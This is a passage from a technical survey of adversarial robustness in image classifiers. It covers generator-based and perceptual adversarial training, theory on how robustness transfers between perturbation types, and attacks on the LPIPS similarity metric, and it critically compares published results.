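The AC-GAN attack produced only digits and faces. Diffusion models can generate varied photographs of many classes, so they can be used to attack ImageNet classifiers. A GAN generates an image in a single pass, whereas a diffusion model takes many steps, so an attacker can compute the classifier's gradient between steps and push the unfinished image towards a wrong label. The remaining steps tend to remove anything unnatural that this introduces, and the requested class helps keep the subject the same.

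An attacker can also add noise to an existing photograph and adjust the image while the model removes the noise. The result keeps much of the photograph's layout, so it can again be compared with an original. In either case, strong adjustments may change what the picture shows, so people still have to check the label.

### Training on StyleGAN pictures

A defender can use the same kind of search to make training images. Poursaeed and colleagues do this in a method they call Generative Adversarial Training. It uses StyleGAN, a generator with two kinds of adjustable inputs at each layer. The style inputs control broad features in some layers and finer ones in others. In pictures of bedrooms, these features range from the camera's viewpoint, through the furniture, to colours and materials. The noise inputs control small random details.

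The method makes a training picture as follows:

1. Generate an ordinary picture from random inputs.
2. Find the class that the classifier considers least likely, and compute the gradient of the loss for that class with respect to the style and noise inputs.
3. Move the inputs a small step in the direction that makes this class more likely.
4. Repeat until the classifier makes a mistake. Discard the picture if this takes more than about ten steps.

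The classifier then trains on equal numbers of clean and adversarial pictures. The method changes different groups of layers separately to make the pictures more varied.

The attack has no pixel limit, but its ten steps of 0.004 can move a style input by at most 0.04. The classifier therefore learns to resist small changes to a generator's inputs, but not every adversarial picture that people can recognise. The limit does keep the labels reliable. When three workers labelled each of 4,800 adversarial pictures, the majority chose the intended label 99.2% of the time.

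Poursaeed and colleagues tested the method on ten kinds of scene from LSUN, a large photograph collection. The table compares it with training on PGD noise and with perceptual adversarial training, which limits how different the changed image looks rather than how much its pixel values change. The spatial attack shifts pixels slightly out of place.

| Test | Trained on StyleGAN pictures | Trained on PGD noise | Perceptual training |
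|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 89.5% | 81.2% | 72.4% |
| StyleGAN attack | 78.4% | 6.3% | 18.3% |
| PGD noise | 39.4% | 56.7% | 40.1% |
| Spatial attack | 47.8% | 5.1% | 46.3% |
| Recolouring | 52.3% | 37.9% | 42.5% |
| Perceptual attack | 28.9% | 2.8% | 30.1% |

Training on StyleGAN images gave some protection against every attack, whereas training on noise gave almost none against the StyleGAN attack. Poursaeed and colleagues report an average of 42.1% on unseen attacks for StyleGAN training, compared with 36.5% for perceptual training. But these averages cover different attacks, and only the perceptual training average includes the StyleGAN attack. On the three attacks that neither method trained on, StyleGAN training averages 46.5% and perceptual training 43.0%. This lead in robustness is small, and the 17-point lead in clean accuracy is more striking.

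### Did accuracy really improve?

Compared with ordinary training, Generative Adversarial Training raised clean accuracy from 88.9% to 89.5% on LSUN scenes, from 95.7% to 96.2% on faces, and from 96.1% to 96.5% on CIFAR-10. Poursaeed and colleagues attribute the gains to the realism of StyleGAN's images. Training on these images also helps with real ones because the two are similar, whereas norm-bounded noise produces images unlike any photograph.

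Two comparisons support this. When Poursaeed and colleagues trained on weak noise with a cap on the number of steps, clean accuracy still fell, so the mildness of the StyleGAN attack can't be the whole explanation. Training on AC-GAN images made by the method of Song and colleagues also lowered clean accuracy, by 1.3 points on MNIST, 1.4 on SVHN and 1.1 on CelebA, so using a generator is evidently not enough to prevent a drop. Poursaeed and colleagues think the AC-GAN search harms image quality because it requires two classifiers to disagree.

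However, the gains are only about half a point, and the ordinary networks trained only on real photographs. Some or all of the improvement may come from the additional generated pictures rather than from the attacks on them. A comparison with a network trained on additional unaltered StyleGAN pictures would have settled this. Training with unrealistic attacks can also preserve accuracy. AdvProp, which trains on noise but uses separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked pictures, reached 89.4% on the same scenes.

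### What "provable" covers

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Unrestricted Adversarial Training without Compromise with Generalizability*, make a stronger claim about accuracy. Their method, PUAT, trains four networks together. An attacker network alters the random numbers fed to a generator so that the classifier mislabels the resulting pictures. A discriminator learns to tell genuine pairs of a picture and a label from false ones. The false pairs come from the generator and from the classifier, which predicts labels for unlabelled photographs, and both are trained to produce pairs that pass as genuine. The classifier also learns from labelled photographs and from the attacker's pictures.

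The proof compares three probability distributions over such pairs: the real one, P, the generator's, P_G, and the classifier's, P_C. If the discriminator is always the best possible, the contest between the networks ends at

P = (P_G + P_C)/2.

Zhang and colleagues then argue that when P_C = P_G = P, the same classifier can minimize both the loss on labelled photographs and the loss on adversarial pictures. At that point, accuracy and robustness do not conflict.

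"Provable" therefore describes an ideal end point of training and does not certify the label of any picture. The proof requires a generator that reproduces the real distribution exactly, labels included, and training that reaches the optimum. The end point is also very demanding, because when pictures are unambiguous, P_C = P means that the classifier labels every natural picture correctly. Such a classifier has no natural-looking adversarial examples by definition. The theorem has little bearing on classifiers that still make mistakes, which are the ones for which people observe a trade-off.

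Zhang and colleagues also bound how far P can be from the average of P_G and P_C when the data are limited. They use the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. With high probability, its square is at most

b/2 + L/4 + √(log(1/δ)/8m) + √(log(1/δ)/32n),

where m and n are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled pictures, L is the discriminator's best score on the training data, and δ sets the level of confidence. The last two terms shrink as the data grow. But b is one plus the largest log ratio between P and that average, so it equals 1 even when they match perfectly. The bound on the distance can thus never fall below √0.5, or about 0.71. It is too loose to show that an actual generator comes close to the real data.

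### PUAT's accuracy in practice

The evidence for PUAT is therefore experimental. In one set of experiments on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues kept the labels of 4,000 training pictures and removed them from another 46,000. Ordinary training, which used only the labelled pictures, reached a clean accuracy of 70.52%. PUAT reached 76.96% with the same labelled pictures and 83.47% when it also used the unlabelled ones. About half of the gain thus came from the unlabelled pictures, so the other half is better evidence for the method itself.

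Later experiments tested robustness against AutoAttack at 8/255 and Song and colleagues' attack. The table compares PUAT with TRADES, which uses only labelled pictures, and with robust self-training, which predicts labels for the unlabelled pictures and then trains on norm-bounded noise.

| Test | TRADES | Robust self-training | PUAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 55.27% | 71.80% | 83.02% |
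| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 26.77% | 41.81% | 43.74% |
| CIFAR-10, generated pictures | 64.64% | 89.01% | 92.55% |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 34.23% | 50.34% | 51.95% |
| CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | 11.99% | 13.36% | 17.16% |
| CIFAR-100, generated pictures | 24.56% | 41.82% | 38.32% |

On CIFAR-10, PUAT's main advantage over robust self-training is higher clean accuracy. The high scores on generated pictures are limited evidence of robustness, because all three methods did better on them than on unaltered test photographs. Either the attack was weak or the generated pictures were unusually easy. On CIFAR-100, robust self-training resisted the generated pictures better than PUAT, although it had trained only against noise.

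PUAT's CIFAR-10 figures also look ordinary beside results that use all the labels. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues was about four points more accurate on clean pictures and did slightly better under AutoAttack, but it was still about eight points less accurate on clean pictures than the same network with ordinary training. PUAT is a good way to use scarce labels, but these results don't show that a network can become robust without losing accuracy on clean pictures when labels are plentiful.

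The CIFAR-100 results are the clearest evidence against the claim in the title. Ordinary training reached 59.02% accuracy on clean images, seven points more than PUAT, even though it used only the labelled part of the data.

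## Why robustness to one kind of change does not carry over to others

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was about 46% accurate under faint noise, but only 8.4% accurate when Hosseini and Poovendran shifted the images' colours. Other networks trained on L∞ noise were 5% to 7% accurate when an attacker changed 20 pixels. Researchers have proposed several explanations for such failures, but a good explanation must also account for the robustness that does carry over.

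### How much carries over

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, tested 706 robust models on attacks that the models had not met in training. For CIFAR-10 networks trained on L∞ noise, they fitted two straight lines:

accuracy under other norm-bounded attacks ≈ 13.1 + 0.66 · a

accuracy under attacks without a norm limit ≈ 0.7 + 0.37 · a

Here a is the percentage accuracy under the training attack. The norm-bounded attacks were larger L∞ noise and L2 noise. The others were recolouring, small spatial shifts and two attacks that limit how different the altered image looks from the original. A network with 70% accuracy under the training attack would keep about 59% accuracy under the norm-bounded attacks and 27% under the others.

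The lines are fitted across different models, so a larger network or more training data could raise both figures at once. The second line also fits the data loosely. For example, a 2020 network by Pang and colleagues kept 54% accuracy under the training attack and averaged 46% under the unseen ones, while a network by Wang, Pang and colleagues kept 71% and averaged 36%.

Training against one kind of change can reduce accuracy under others. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes against five kinds of attack, each at several strengths. Training against strong elastic attacks, which bend the picture, improved accuracy under those attacks but reduced it under the other four kinds. Training on L2 noise carried over better than training on L∞ noise.

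Robustness to other changes also depends on the network's architecture and pretraining. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 pretrained networks after further training against L∞ noise of 4/255. Convolutional networks with ordinary pretraining on large labelled datasets often did best across clean pictures, three kinds of norm-bounded noise and random corruptions.

### Training constrains only the set it searched

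The simplest explanation is that the training loss depends only on images in the permitted set. If each pixel may change by at most 8/255, a blur that changes an edge pixel by 85/255 falls outside that set, so training does not directly constrain how the network responds to it.

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) formalize this in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*. A threat model N gives each image x a set N(x) of permitted versions, and L_N is the average loss on the worst permitted version of each image. The trainer knows a source threat model S, but the attacker uses a larger target threat model T that contains S. For example, T might contain all noise up to 8/255 and slight blurs. The goal is to limit how far L_T can exceed L_S.

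They split the network into a feature extractor h, which turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a final classifier. The variation of h is the largest distance between the features of two permitted versions, averaged over images:

V(h, N) = average over x of [ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ].

The bound is then

L_T − L_S ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T),

where σ limits how fast the classifier's output can change with the features, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with the output. To see why it holds, take the worst version of an image in S and the worst version in T. Both belong to T(x), so their features can't be further apart than the largest distance within T(x). Multiplying that distance by σ and ρ gives the largest possible difference in loss.

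A trainer who doesn't know T can't compute V(h, T). Dai and colleagues therefore add a condition. There must be an increasing function s, which approaches zero as its input does, such that

V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S))

for every feature extractor that training could produce. If so, reducing variation on the known set also lowers the limit on the unknown one.

The condition generally fails for ordinary training, because S then contains only the original picture and variation on S is always zero, however strongly the network reacts to other pictures. For linear feature extractors, Dai and colleagues prove that a suitable s exists between norm balls, provided the extractor doesn't stretch some directions vastly more than others. A linear extractor's response is proportional to the change, so it can't be flat inside one ball and steep just outside. But a deep network's features might stay constant for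 noise up to 8/255 and jump at 9/255.

There is no proof for deep networks, but Dai and colleagues measured variation in 315 saved versions of CIFAR-10 networks for each source. They then found the lowest straight line that lay above all the points:

| Source S | Target T | Slope of the line |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ noise, 8/255 | L∞ noise, 16/255 | 1.72 |
| L∞ noise, 8/255 | S plus L2 noise, 0.5 | 1.00 |
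| L2 noise, 0.5 | L2 noise, 1 | 1.14 |
| L2 noise, 0.5 | S plus L∞ noise, 8/255 | 16.12 |

The low slopes in the first two rows are consistent with the finding that robustness from L∞ training carries over strongly to other norm-bounded attacks. The last row is consistent with another result from Li and colleagues, who found that unseen attacks lowered accuracy by an average of 42 points for L2-trained CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 18 for L∞-trained ones.

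Kang and colleagues found the opposite ranking, probably because they used larger L2 limits. On a CIFAR-10 image, an L∞ limit of 8/255 allows noise with an L2 size of up to 1.74, and an L2 limit of 0.5 is only 29% of that. In their comparison, each L2 limit was 77% of the maximum L2 size that the matching L∞ limit allowed.

These slopes cover only norm-bounded noise, so we can't tell from them whether the condition holds for blur or recolouring. Dai and colleagues also warn that the bound can be loose and may predict the actual loss poorly. Because the bound is only an upper limit, it is consistent with the harm done by elastic training but doesn't explain it.

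### A penalty on variation

Variation regularisation adds the variation on S to the training loss, which becomes the average over images of

max over x′ in S(x) of loss(x′) + λ · max over x′, x″ in S(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for the second maximum by adjusting two versions of the image at once. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. In most of the experiments, h outputs the class scores.

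The penalty discourages a drop in the correct class's lead even where the ordinary loss is zero. Suppose the correct class leads by ten points on the original picture and by one point at the edge of the permitted set. Krishna's loss is zero throughout, because it requires a lead of only one point. But the lead is shrinking quickly, and a slightly larger change could reverse it.

The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last column combines the spatial attack with larger noise and recolouring. In the last two columns, a picture counts as correct only if the training attack also fails on it.

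| Training | Clean accuracy | Training attack | Spatial attack | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ noise, 8/255 | 82.8% | 47.5% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| L∞ noise with penalty | 72.9% | 48.8% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| L2 noise, 0.5 | 88.5% | 66.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| L2 noise with penalty | 85.2% | 67.4% | 34.4% | 11.8% |

The penalty improved resistance to attacks that were not used in training, as the theory suggests, but accuracy under all attacks stayed low. For the L∞-trained networks, recolouring caused no errors beyond those that noise already caused. That recolouring attack keeps colours close to the originals, whereas Hosseini and Poovendran's attack could turn red into green. Whether robustness carries over therefore depends on the size of a change as well as its kind.

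A defender may also learn of new attacks one at a time. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) describes networks that are trained further whenever a new attack appears. Without an added constraint, they may lose their robustness to the first attack. The proposed remedy is again a penalty, this time on how far attacks move the class scores.

### A set without a formula

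If training protects only against the changes it searches, protecting against every change that keeps a picture's meaning would require searching all of them. This is hard with PGD, which has to return to the permitted set after each step. Returning is simple when the set has a numerical limit, as with L∞ noise or the settings of a blur, but no such limit defines the set of all pictures that people would call a cat.

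A better measure of distance can't fully solve this. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines a distance as aligned with human labels if every picture is closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class. With such a distance, a classifier could label every picture correctly from one labelled example per class, by choosing the class of the nearest example. Building the distance is therefore as hard as the original classification task.

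Asking people whether each altered picture keeps its meaning is too slow for training, since checking every step of a ten-step attack on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures would take 500,000 judgements per epoch. Training methods instead use substitutes, such as the auxiliary classifier of Song and colleagues, small steps in a generator's inputs, or a learned measure of perceived difference. These substitutes may accept pictures whose original label no longer fits or exclude many valid ones.

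This explains why nobody trains directly against the full unrestricted set, but not why noise training fails against colour shifts. A trainer can describe a colour shift with two numbers, and Hosseini and Poovendran had some success training against such shifts.

### Larger sets and changed labels

Another possible remedy, enlarging the norm ball until it contains the other changes, would also let in pictures of other things. The slight blur that moves an edge pixel by 85/255 would need an L∞ limit of 1/3, but Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which noise of only 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and noise of 32/255 could turn one class into another. At a limit of 1/2, an attacker could turn every picture into the same plain grey.

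Adversarial training can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. A classifier is too sensitive if it changes its label when people would not change theirs, and too invariant if it keeps its label when people would change theirs. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that makes people label an image differently. If training limits changes to a size below ε*, the classifier may still fail on larger changes that don't affect people's label. If the limit is above ε*, training teaches the classifier to ignore a change that does affect it.

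Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, an L2 change of 19. Random noise of the same L2 size left the goldfinch easy to recognise, so any L2 limit that allows the noise also allows the pineapple.

They tested the conflict on MNIST. For each digit, their program found the training image of a different digit that came closest to it after a small shift or rotation, then altered the original towards that image within a set limit. One researcher also altered digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labels agreed on a new digit. With L∞ changes of up to 0.4, 37% of the automatic alterations and 88% of those made by hand succeeded.

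One network was certified to keep the original label on at least 87% of test digits under any change within this limit. It kept the original label on 96% of the automatically altered digits, but matched the labels people gave the altered images on only 63%. On the digits altered by hand, it matched people's labels on 12%. The proof is correct, but the original label counts as right in it even when the change makes people see a different digit.

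Robust training made networks more likely to mislabel images whose meaning had changed. On digits that a change of up to 0.3 had turned into another digit, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network trained on L∞ noise of up to 0.3 never agreed with them.

Such a network can still score well on the test set, because MNIST digits are centred and tidy, and ambiguous ones are rare. A network may also learn shortcuts that noise can't easily disturb. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that an MNIST digit is an 8, but it isn't what makes the digit an 8. When Tramèr and colleagues added shifts and rotations to the training attack, networks agreed with people more often, but those trained on large noise still did worse than an ordinary network.

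The MNIST limits are about ten times the usual 8/255. At 8/255, Bartoldson and colleagues found that about 7% of attacked CIFAR-10 test pictures no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and their preliminary results suggest that the attacks used in training produce such pictures too. These pictures are too few to explain why noise-trained networks fail on most colour-shifted pictures. Attacks that change what a picture shows mainly explain why raising the limit does not solve the problem. They might also explain the harm from strong elastic training, but Kang and colleagues did not have people label the distorted pictures.

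Robustness to one kind of change can conflict with robustness to another, even when neither change alters the correct label. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves this for a simplified task with one strong feature and many weak ones. A classifier that relies on the strong feature can resist small L∞ noise, but a small shift or rotation can hide that feature among the weak ones. A classifier that ignores the strong feature resists that change but becomes vulnerable to noise.

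### Semantics-preserving adversarial training

Lee, Lee and Lee (2020), in *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Training*, try to stop the training attack from changing what a picture shows. An attack on a fairly robust network often adds features of another class, such as making a ship look partly like an airplane. The network then trains on an ambiguous picture labeled "ship".

Their method changes the loss that the attack maximises. It assigns 1 − α of the label to the correct class and divides the remaining α equally among the others. With ten classes and α = 0.2, the correct class gets 0.8 and each of the others about 0.022. Making one wrong class more likely now lowers part of the loss, so the attack gains less by adding features of that class to the image. The weight update still uses the ordinary label, which is assigned entirely to the correct class.

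The gains were small. On CIFAR-10, the method raised the accuracy of TRADES under 20-step PGD from 57.3% to 58.2% but reduced clean accuracy from 86.0% to 84.6%. With MART, another training variant, accuracy rose by 1.1 points under PGD but fell by 1.7 points under a different noise attack.

The best α rose with the training limit. For accuracy under noise of 8/255, it was 0 with a training limit of 4/255, 0.2 with 8/255 and 0.4 with 16/255. This is consistent with larger limits producing more ambiguous pictures. But a higher α also weakens the attack, which could by itself compensate for too large a limit. Lee and colleagues tested only L∞ noise, so it is unknown whether their method helps robustness carry over to other kinds of change.

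### A mismatch in dimension

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, attribute adversarial examples to the enormous range of pictures that a network assigns to each class. They started from random noise and adjusted it by gradient ascent until the network gave a chosen class, such as "cat", a probability above 90%. Repeating this many times produced a sample of the pictures that the network confidently assigns to that class, most of which looked like noise to people.

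They then estimated how many directions the sample spreads in, using the participation ratio:

d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance along one independent direction. Three equal variances give d = 3, while variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 1.4, because nearly all the spread is in one direction.

For photographs of one CIFAR-10 class, d was about 10. For an ordinary network's sample, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and even for the most robust networks it was about 250. On ImageNet, d was about 20 for photographs of one class and more than 130,000 out of a possible 150,528 for an ordinary network's sample.

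A set that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost every picture, so a small change to the picture can reach it. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with a class shaped like a large d-dimensional ellipsoid in D-dimensional space. The average squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is roughly (D − d)/6, plus a correction when d is large. In simulations with D = 3,072, this average fell from about 500 for small d to about 50 when d = D.

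Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have classes with lower dimensions that were farther from random images. In one of the most robust networks, samples from the classes with the lowest dimensions, between 80 and 140, were recognisable to people as a horse, a dog and a deer.

These results are correlations, since nobody reduced the dimension directly to see whether robustness increased. Adversarial training might change the two independently. The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks, which typically give correctly classified photographs a probability of only 60% to 70%. Their lower confidence may therefore explain part of their lower dimension. One network whose classes had dimensions of 1,397 to 3,016 still had 43% robust accuracy, so moderate robustness doesn't require a low dimension.

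The ellipsoid is also only a rough guide. Noise of 8/255 has a squared length of at most 3, far less than the 50 in the simulation. The comparison uses only photographs to represent what people can recognise, but people would also recognise a cat in a drawing or under faint noise.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) offers a competing geometric explanation, in which attacks exploit overlap between features that share too few dimensions inside the network. When a bottleneck in the network was narrowed, accuracy under random corruptions fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, along with clean accuracy. Adversarial robustness was low at every width. The paper treats this as evidence that lack of capacity doesn't cause adversarial vulnerability, but robustness that was already low could not have fallen much further as the bottleneck narrowed.

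If Salvatore and colleagues are right, lowering the dimension should protect against small changes of every kind, because the wrong classes would be further away in most directions. Li and colleagues found positive slopes, which is consistent with this, but dimension alone doesn't explain why robustness carries over so much more weakly to attacks without a norm limit. Salvatore and colleagues compared dimension only with robustness to L∞ noise, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Comparing dimension with accuracy under blur or recolouring in the same networks would be a more direct test.

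## Training against a measure of perceived difference

No formula picks out every picture that people would call a cat, but the set of pictures that look almost the same as a given photograph may be easier to approximate. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) trained classifiers against such pictures. Their method, perceptual adversarial training (PAT), keeps the training loop of Mądry and colleagues but replaces the norm ball with a limit on how different the altered image looks from the original.

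Suppose d*(x, x′) measured how different two images look to people. The attacker could then replace x with any x′ for which d*(x, x′) ≤ ε*, where ε* is the point at which people start to notice a change. This limit allows faint noise, tiny shifts and slight recolouring, but not a sticker or a strong blur, even if everyone still recognises the picture. The attacker therefore has far fewer images to choose from than in an unrestricted attack.

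### LPIPS, a distance between activations

Nobody can compute d* exactly, so Laidlaw and colleagues use LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which Richard Zhang and others introduced in 2018. LPIPS runs both images through a trained image classifier and compares the activations, the numbers that each layer passes on to the next. At every position in the image, a layer has one activation per channel, and each channel responds to a particular kind of pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. The calculation has four steps:

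1. Record the activations at several layers, such as the first five of AlexNet.
2. At each position, scale the list of activations to length 1.
3. Divide each layer's numbers by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate.
4. Join all the numbers into one long list, φ(x).

The distance between two images is then

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

For example, activations of 3 and 4 at one position are scaled to 0.6 and 0.8. If an alteration doubles both activations, the scaled values stay the same. If it swaps them, the scaled values before and after are 0.28 apart. In a layer with 64 positions, a swap at one position gives a distance of 0.28/8, or about 0.035, and a swap at every position gives 0.28.

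The original LPIPS also weights the channels to match human judgements, but Laidlaw and colleagues leave out the weights. The activations can come from a separate network, usually AlexNet, or from the classifier itself, in which case the distance changes as the classifier learns.

### Searching without a simple projection

The attacker's problem is now

max over x̃ of loss(f(x̃), y), subject to ‖φ(x) − φ(x̃)‖₂ ≤ ε,

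where f is the classifier. The loss in the attack is the highest wrong score minus the correct score, so the attack succeeds once it is above zero.

PGD can enforce an L∞ limit by clipping each pixel value separately. But the LPIPS distance depends on all the pixels together, and no formula gives the nearest permitted image, so Laidlaw and colleagues developed two approximate attacks.

Perceptual PGD keeps the two parts of ordinary PGD, a step and a projection. For a small change δ, the activations change by about Jδ, where J is a table of slopes with a row for every activation and a column for every pixel value. The best step of a given LPIPS size points in the direction

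(JᵀJ)⁻¹ · gradient of the loss,

which favours changes that raise the loss a lot but barely move the activations. JᵀJ is far too large to invert, so the attack approximates the answer with five rounds of the conjugate gradient method, which only needs to multiply JᵀJ by single vectors. If the step goes too far, Newton's method moves the image back along the slope of the distance, usually in two or three steps.

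The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) turns the limit into a penalty and maximises

loss(f(x̃), y) − λ · max(0, d(x, x̃) − ε).

With a limit of 0.5, the penalty for an image at a distance of 0.6 is 0.001 if λ = 0.01 and 10 if λ = 100. The attack starts with λ = 0.01 and runs five rounds of gradient ascent, multiplying λ by ten whenever a round ends outside the limit. If the final image is still outside, the attack projects it back within the limit.

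Five rounds are too slow for training, so PAT raises λ from 1 to 10 in a single round and skips the projection. When PAT uses the classifier itself to measure distance, ten steps take 21 forward and 11 backward passes, compared with ten of each for PGD.

### Does the distance match what people notice?

Laidlaw and colleagues showed online workers a photograph and an altered version for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven attacks at three strengths each. They compared the average LPIPS distance for each attack and strength with the share of pairs the workers called different. With AlexNet's activations, the correlation was 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. Even with an untrained network, LPIPS matched the workers' answers better than the L2 distance did.

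The correlation is between averages over many images, so it doesn't show that LPIPS is reliable for each image, which training requires. At the medium strength, workers noticed L∞ noise of 4/255 in 11% of pairs and recolouring in 42%. They noticed LPA in 27% of pairs and perceptual PGD in 9%, although both had the same LPIPS limit of 0.5. Workers called only 4.1% of identical pairs different, so "imperceptible" is too strong a word for some of these attacks.

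### Results on attacks left out of training

The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L∞ noise of 8/255, L2 noise of 1, a spatial attack that shifts pixels slightly, and the recolouring attack ReColorAdv. The last column gives the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly under all four attacks.

| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | Spatial | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
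| L∞ noise | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| L2 noise | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% |
| PAT, own activations | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% |
| PAT, AlexNet activations | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

ImageNet-100 contains every tenth ImageNet class. The tests on it used the medium attack strengths from the human study and added an attack on the frequency values that JPEG compression stores.

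| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | Spatial | Recolouring | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ noise | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| L2 noise | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| PAT, own activations | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |
| PAT, AlexNet activations | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% |

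PAT's advantage is greatest under the spatial attack, which defeats most noise-trained networks. L∞ training is still better against L∞ noise. PAT networks are usually less accurate on clean pictures, but on ImageNet-100 the AlexNet version of PAT matched L2 training on clean pictures and was twice as accurate under all five attacks.

On CIFAR-10, a model trained with PAT was more accurate under the spatial attack than a model trained on that attack, which had 53.9% accuracy. Laidlaw and colleagues suspected that this was because PAT trains on a wider range of changes. Doubling the limit in spatial training raised its accuracy to 76.1%, which supports this explanation.

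The size of PAT's limit matters just as much. Because the training attack skips the projection, it can overshoot the limit. When Laidlaw and colleagues added a projection, accuracy under all four CIFAR-10 attacks fell from 21.9% to 5.8%, about the same as with a limit of 0.4 instead of 0.5. With AlexNet's activations, lowering the limit from 1 to 0.7 reduced accuracy under all four attacks from 27.8% to 16.7% but raised clean accuracy from 71.6% to 80.0%. Part of PAT's robustness therefore comes from training on larger changes, which also lowers clean accuracy.

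A single limit can work for PAT because attacks that are about equally noticeable have similar LPIPS distances, while their L∞ distances vary widely.

Dai and colleagues object that LPIPS attacks already include many of the supposedly unseen attacks. The overlap is large but incomplete. On CIFAR-10, the average test attack exceeded the training limit by 13% when PAT used AlexNet's activations and by 76% when it used the classifier's own. Adding their variation penalty to PAT improved accuracy under LPIPS attacks by 21%.

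PAT was much less successful against the set of perturbations it was meant to cover. Under LPA with AlexNet's activations, the best PAT network kept 9.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100. One ImageNet-100 network kept at least 39.6% when the attacks used its own activations and a limit of 0.25. Laidlaw and colleagues doubled the limit for AlexNet because its distances tend to be about twice as large, so the two tests should have been roughly comparable. Robustness to attacks limited by one network's LPIPS distance evidently doesn't guarantee robustness to attacks limited by another's.

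### Fooling the distance

Because a neural network computes LPIPS, an attacker can search for images that make the distance wrong. Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, made it both too small and too large. They first measured the LPIPS distance between a photograph and a slightly noisy copy. Without exceeding that distance, they could move the photograph towards a completely different picture until the L2 change was about 16 times as large as the noise. In a second attack, they made changes that were hard to see but produced an LPIPS distance about three times the average between unrelated photographs.

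The first kind of error puts images that look very different inside PAT's permitted set, where training may attach the wrong label to them. The second kind leaves out changes that people can hardly see, so PAT doesn't train on them.

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested the simpler judgement of which of two distorted images is closer to a reference. They used 12,227 cases in which all the human judges had agreed, and altered the closer image to make its measured distance from the reference larger than the other's. PGD noise of just under 4/255 reversed 78% of LPIPS's correct judgements with AlexNet and 88% with VGG, another standard network, but only 24% of those made with the plain L2 distance. Changing a single pixel reversed 82% for LPIPS with AlexNet. Ghildyal and Liu judged by eye that the changes were imperceptible and did not run a new study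 of human viewers.

Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, reran the perceptual PGD attack on PAT using CIFAR-10. They replaced LPIPS with R-LPIPS, a version trained to resist noise, and kept the limit at 0.5. The accuracy of PAT with AlexNet's activations fell from 26.6% to 4.3%. This drop may overstate PAT's weakness, because R-LPIPS gives smaller distances to noise, so the same limit may permit larger changes than it did with LPIPS. The only evidence that people couldn't see these changes is a set of sample images.

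The same paper reports that L∞ noise of 0.05 (about 13/255), which it describes as nearly imperceptible, pushed nearly all ImageNet-100 pictures beyond an LPIPS distance of 0.5. But workers in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues noticed smaller noise, of 8/255, in 39% of pairs, so this result is weaker evidence of an error in LPIPS than it seems.

### Distances built to resist attack

Kettunen and colleagues proposed E-LPIPS, which averages the distance over many random shifts, flips, colour changes and reductions in size, applied identically to both images. Averaging over random transformations doesn't make a classifier robust, but they argue that a distance is harder to fool because the attacker must control activations throughout the network, not just its output. Even when the attack accounted for the transformations, it could move a photograph only 3 times as far as the noise, compared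 with 16 times for LPIPS. E-LPIPS agreed with people about as often as LPIPS did. But when Ghildyal and Liu shifted pixels slightly to fool the AlexNet version of LPIPS and reused the images, E-LPIPS reversed 21% of its correct judgements, while the VGG version of LPIPS reversed only 6%.

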